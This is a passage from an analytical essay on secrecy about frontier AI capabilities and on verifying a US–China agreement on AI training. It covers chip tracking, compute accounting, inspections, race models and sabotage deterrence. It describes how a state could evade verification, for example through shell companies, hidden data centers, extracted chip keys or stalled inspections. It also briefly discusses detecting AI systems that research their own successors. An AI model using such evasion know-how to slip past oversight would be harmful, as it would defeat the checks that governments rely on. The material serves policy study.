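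Outsiders can still infer something about where the weaknesses are. The statement recommends moving to post-quantum cryptography, new systems meant to withstand quantum computers, because the mathematics behind them does not share the weaknesses. These systems mainly replace older methods of exchanging keys and signing messages, so the weaknesses are probably in some of those methods. But outsiders cannot tell how practical an attack would be, and US agencies did not make this clearer. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, one of the three, separately warned of "a significant threat". Both descriptions would fit an attack that is dangerous but not yet easy to carry out.

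Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how its Mythos model had helped find attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them did little harm. A developer that publishes its harmless discoveries and withholds its dangerous ones is probably behaving responsibly, but anyone who judges its models by the published discoveries will underestimate what the models can do.

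### Is AI more open than weapons research?

AI is arguably harder to keep secret than Cold War weapons were. AI companies compete for customers by selling access to their models, which rivals can test the day they go on sale. They also compete for investors, and may have to disclose their progress to shareholders, which nuclear weapons laboratories never had to do. Cotra notes that in early November, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Employees also take ideas with them when they change companies, and leaks are common. In the spring of 2026, a leaked draft announcement revealed the Mythos model before Anthropic was ready to introduce it.

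In 2024 Gupta and colleagues argued that leading AI research quickly becomes public, so a state was unlikely to have better models than those anyone could download. This was reasonable for software that recognizes ships, but already doubtful for the most capable language models, because OpenAI had refused in 2023 to disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training compute.

Developers have since published less. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which a Stanford-led team compiles, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The team changed its questions and added companies in 2025, so that year's average is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. But training data and training compute were among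 the subjects companies disclosed least about, and an outsider would need to know both to judge how efficient a developer has become. Ho likewise found too little public data on the later stages of training to estimate how fast they are improving.

Competition therefore encourages companies to advertise what their models can do and to hide how they achieved it. Anthropic gave competition as the reason for its redactions. Employees who change jobs mostly carry information to other companies, and stolen information goes to whoever arranged the theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit China. The public saw almost none of those files, though Google's rivals might have learned a great deal from them.

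Commercial openness is also delayed, because customers see a model only once its developer releases it, and by then the developer may already be using a better one. A government laboratory that trains a model for its own use has no customers or investors to attract, so it might never release the model.

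## Verifying an AI agreement between rivals

A government that never releases its models could still agree to announce when it is about to train a large one. Daley examines an agreement in which the United States and China would each have to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. The agreement would give each government some warning without capping how capable the models become. Daley assumes that both want this because they expect the competition to continue and doubt that a small lead would last.

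Laws in both countries would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records they could not secretly alter. A joint secretariat would compare these records with a list of chips and ask to visit a site if the two did not match.

### Where to set the limit

Satellites can show a rival's largest data centers, but not which training runs their owners are planning. The declaration therefore depends on cooperation, as does agreeing on what to declare. Daley does not name a limit, but four of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban training runs above a fixed size, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations depending on the proposal.

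The lower the limit, the smaller a hidden site can be and still exceed it. Parshall estimated that 20,000 H100s would need two years to complete a run of 10²⁷ calculations. At the same speed, 200 chips could complete 10²⁵ calculations in two years, and 20 could complete 10²⁴. This probably explains why the proposal with the lowest limit would also monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s. The speed is optimistic, since DeepSeek's chips ran at less than half of it when training V3.

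| H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁵ calculations | Time for 10²⁷ calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 10,000 (about the smallest site that satellites readily reveal) | 15 days | 4 years |
| 1,112,000 (Colossus 2) | 3 hours | 13 days |

A high limit on training compute makes small hidden sites matter much less. But the largest known sites could complete a forbidden training run in two weeks, which leaves little time to react. The limit would also have to fall as training methods improved.

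### Counting the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart favor tracking AI chips over searching for secret data centers. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a group of small data centers could do the work of a large one. But the chips come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

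Monitors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data center. Inspectors would count the chips there and install cameras to make sure none left. This could start immediately, but only with the permission of the country where the chips are. Monitors would also need help from Taiwan and other places outside the agreement. They would have to include Huawei's chips, and the supply chain will become harder to monitor if China learns to make advanced chips without foreign equipment.

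A chip could also report its own location. Servers in known places would send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometers away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracts the key can have another machine answer in the chip's place.

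Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods into three classes by whose cooperation they need:

- **Little or none from the suspected country:** remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- **The suspected country's permission:** inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers.
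- **Agreements on chip design that include the manufacturers:** location tracking, and chips that automatically report forbidden uses.

The methods in the first class can partly check a declared inventory. For example, a country that imports far more chips than its declared sites need is probably hiding some. Wasil and colleagues also suggest how a state might evade each method. It could use shell companies, make its own chips, put a data center inside a power plant or pump its heat into a large body of water.

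Chips already in use are the hardest to count. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if monitors track every new chip, they need to search only for those that owners failed to declare when the agreement began. But the owners of China's smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, may not want to admit having them. An agreement might have to include an amnesty for owners who come forward.

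### Checking what declared chips do

Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting. A data center's operator lists what its chips did, monitors check the list, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run.

Monitoring has to be very thorough. At Parshall's speed, a run of 10²⁷ calculations takes about 350 million chip-hours. A country with 2 million H100s, roughly what Epoch's figures imply for China, has 17.5 billion chip-hours a year. Monitors would have to account for 98 percent of those hours to rule out one hidden run of that size, or 99.98 percent if the limit were 10²⁵. This is a worst case, because it assumes that a cheater can combine spare hours from many sites without wasting any. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately make nearly the same assumption so that their proposals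 will still work if it becomes true.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

1. Security features built into AI chips, which would log traces of what the chips do.
2. Network taps, which would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work.
3. Sensors, such as power meters, which would help estimate how much computing took place.
4. Whistleblower programs.
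5. Interviews with staff.
6. Intelligence agencies.

In the third layer, monitors would also repeat parts of the declared work on trusted machines. If an operator had falsified 5 percent of a log and monitors repeated 60 randomly chosen pieces, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false piece.

Each layer is meant to be able to reveal a violation by itself. If every layer had an independent 50 percent chance of doing so, all six would miss only one violation in 64. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers would miss one violation in eight if they were independent, and up to half if the same secrecy defeated them all. For example, the Shenzhen laboratory's false names and isolated teams would make it harder both to find a whistleblower and to conduct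 a useful interview.

Harack and colleagues prefer separate monitoring devices to new features inside the chips. New chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of those in use, and nobody can inspect the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Simpler devices could come from older factories, where both countries could supervise production. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might produce and install them in as little as several months.

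The scheme also needs a data center that both governments help build and guard. Devices in an ordinary data center would compute short strings called commitments from the data passing through its network. A commitment resembles the hashes that investigators use to show that a file has not changed, and it does not reveal the data. The operator would later send the encrypted data to the jointly guarded data center. Machines there would check the data against the commitments, run the other government's tests on it and release only the results. Each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with these machines, which would hold some of both countries' most valuable secrets.

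A simpler option is to limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection is enough for a chatbot's answers, because a word takes up only a few bytes. Ordinary training involves much more data, because chips also exchange corrections to the model's weights, and one full set for a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes. Developers can weaken this control by finding ways to train with less communication.

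| Component | Needs the monitored state's consent? | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, customs records, intelligence agencies | No | In use |
| Inspectors, cameras, staff interviews | Yes | Used in arms control and could start soon |
| Whistleblower programs | Only for legal protection | Used in other fields |
| Chips that process data without revealing it | Yes | On sale, but may not withstand an attack by a state |
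| Network taps and sensors that can check a training run | Yes | Some parts exist, but the complete systems were unproven in 2025 |
| Methods to limit what a check reveals | Yes | Demonstrated on six narrowly defined tasks |
| Jointly trusted data center | Yes | Proposal |
| Protection of secrets from a rival state across the whole system | Yes | Conjecture |

Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but estimated that engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the solutions for monitoring known chips as proposed but not finalized.

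### Inspecting a suspicious site

If satellites, an informant or a gap in the accounts suggested a violation, the secretariat would ask for access. The host could cover unrelated equipment, as the Americans and Russians covered warheads under START. But a visit to a military site would reveal at least that the site had AI chips and roughly how many.

A government can also stall inspectors. In 1991 Iraqi guards kept them out of a base for three days, and the base was empty when they got in. Thousands of chips would be hard to move that quickly, but one person could carry away a model's weights on a drive. Baker and colleagues suggest a treaty could treat refusing access as a violation in itself. This would avoid the mistake American officials made in Iraq, because nobody would have to guess why the host had refused.

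Daley points out that discovering a run after someone has copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants monitoring during training, quick inspections, and penalties the two governments have agreed on beforehand, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. Even these measures would have to work fast, since Colossus 2 could finish a run of 10²⁷ calculations in 13 days.

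### What else the monitors would learn

Daley first warns that the evidence of compliance is mixed with secrets. The same cluster may serve a company's customers, a spy agency and the armed forces. To check the size of a training run, monitors may want to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are working on. The same information could reveal how quickly the country can mobilize its compute and which sites matter for its security. Coe and Vaynman describe this as the transparency–security trade-off.

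He also warns that better monitoring can make spying easier. Even daily reports that a site is complying can reveal other information. If reports from one region stop every August, an analyst may infer that its grid is short of power. An AI system could learn much more by combining the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, and a government could store all this data until it had a better system. The monitored state must therefore consider what a rival might learn from the data years later.

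His third warning is that deciding how much verification is enough is a political judgment, as it was in the 1963 dispute over three inspections or seven. If monitors accounted for 99 percent of a country's chip-hours, supporters could correctly say, by the figures above, that a hidden run of 10²⁷ calculations was impossible. Opponents could reply, also correctly, that the remaining 1 percent was enough for 50 runs of 10²⁵.

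Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying withholds data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Skeptics on the other side use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. He concludes that a technically better monitor can make agreement less likely. That outcome is plausible but not inevitable, since the X-ray device that helped make the INF Treaty workable could distinguish permitted missiles from banned ones while revealing little else.

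The device is an early example of what Daley calls filterability. He wants monitoring systems to separate the proof of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what the systems collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six verification tasks, but they have not shown how to do this for a whole system that a rival government is trying to exploit. Filters also can't control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

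Filtering can also make warnings slower or less precise. A monthly total for a whole country reveals less than daily figures for each site, but a large data center could complete a forbidden run before the total arrived.

Daley proposes joint tests before formal negotiations start, to make it harder to use technical doubts as an excuse. The precedent is a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods for monitoring a nuclear test ban. He considers that pace far too slow for AI.

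### Whether openness makes a race safer

Daley acknowledges that a government would have little reason to accept monitoring if it expected its lead to become permanent. Even if rivals are willing to be open, openness may not make them safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled a race to build the first very powerful AI and found that information can increase the danger.

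In their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, because caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

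Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of its rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The expected loss is *ε*/2, from the extra risk of disaster when the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(2*e*). If that value is more than 1, the balance is at full safety.

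The model has similar solutions for the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. They give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| *μ* | Enmity *e* | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When *μ* is large, cutting safety makes up only a little of the difference between a weak team and a strong one, so all the risks fall. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, and the winner is weak only if both teams are. If teams also know each other's capability, they take risks whenever the two are close, which happens more often than both being weak. Openness therefore makes bitter rivals less safe in most of these examples, but it helps when enmity is lower and cutting safety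 matters a lot.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88 percent chance when it is 10. In one of their examples, with high enmity, openness about both states' capabilities is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close give up a great deal of safety to win.

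Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. During the missile-gap scare, the Americans wrongly believed they were behind and built missiles quickly. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons program and avoided provoking a race. These cases support the model only weakly, because they mostly show how fast states built, not how much safety they gave up.

It is also unclear how decisive an AI race is. Larger training runs improve models fairly predictably, which suggests that a small lead in compute matters, but DeepSeek's success with a small cluster suggests that better ideas can change who is ahead. There is reason to doubt the theory's more reassuring prediction, that states far behind would compete less. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development,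 and those who fell behind took more risks. Governments may behave differently from individuals.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI company that discovers a dangerous capability. Warning others helps them prepare, but it also shows competitors that the company is ahead and may encourage them to speed up. In the model, more advanced companies withhold warnings more often because they have more to lose. If a company's only reason to warn is to prevent a shared accident, its warnings still reduce the overall risk. Rewarding companies for warnings can undo that benefit by encouraging warnings that do more harm than good. A government deciding whether to declare a training run faces a similar choice.

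These models apply more to disclosure alone than to Daley's agreement, because the teams in them respond to information by choosing their own level of safety and cannot agree to be more careful. Armstrong and colleagues note that coordination could let teams avoid a dangerous race. Verification could support such an agreement, while publishing each side's progress without one might make the race worse.

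### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence that does not need a treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that states should be ready to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and corrupting a model to destroying data centers. It adds that this arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of what the other was doing.

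AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) casts doubt on whether states could track a rival's progress in AI. Chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, breakthroughs may come too quickly to detect, and the work is spread over many laboratories. Spying on a rival's progress can also look like stealing its technology. A government might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack by mistake, or overlook a better training method and fail to act.

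High stakes make mistakes more likely. Suppose a government thinks domination by a rival would be ten times as bad as sabotaging the rival's project and suffering the retaliation. If it is sure the sabotage would work, it should act once it believes there is more than a 10 percent chance that the rival is about to succeed. At that threshold, nine out of ten attacks would hit a project that was not about to succeed. Racing on poor information is also dangerous because it can prompt a rival to start racing too (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

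In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They want governments to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, start with mild measures and eventually verify each other's conduct. They also think that AI systems researching their successors without human help would need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene.

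This does not solve the problem of detecting automated research, the activity they most want to deter. METR relied on inside access to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. A foreign intelligence agency would have to manage without that access. It might succeed by stealing internal records, as Hendrycks and Khoja consider security at most laboratories remarkably lax. But if deterrence depended on such theft, better security would make it less reliable.

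Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that the threat may not deter a determined state. Such a state would lose its program whether it gave the program up or a rival destroyed it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even this state would have to spend heavily on protecting its program, which would slow it down.

Threats of sabotage could also make Daley's agreement harder to reach. An attacker could choose targets from the same inventory that monitors use to locate a country's chips. A government that took the threat seriously would have more reason to leave sites off the inventory.

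### Where diplomacy stands

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but had announced no system for checking each other's conduct. After a September summit, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but each would decide what to report.

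Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. Voice of America reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but that no written statement from the talks mentioned it. Such a promise would be among the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues expect checks on AI weapons to remain limited even after five years of work, because inspectors would have to examine the weapons themselves.

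The White House has made more progress with American companies. Reuters reported on December 3 that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month under a voluntary accord signed in September. The accord covers no Chinese companies and gives Beijing no way to check what the auditors find. The audits might still help a later agreement by getting companies used to keeping records that outsiders can check.
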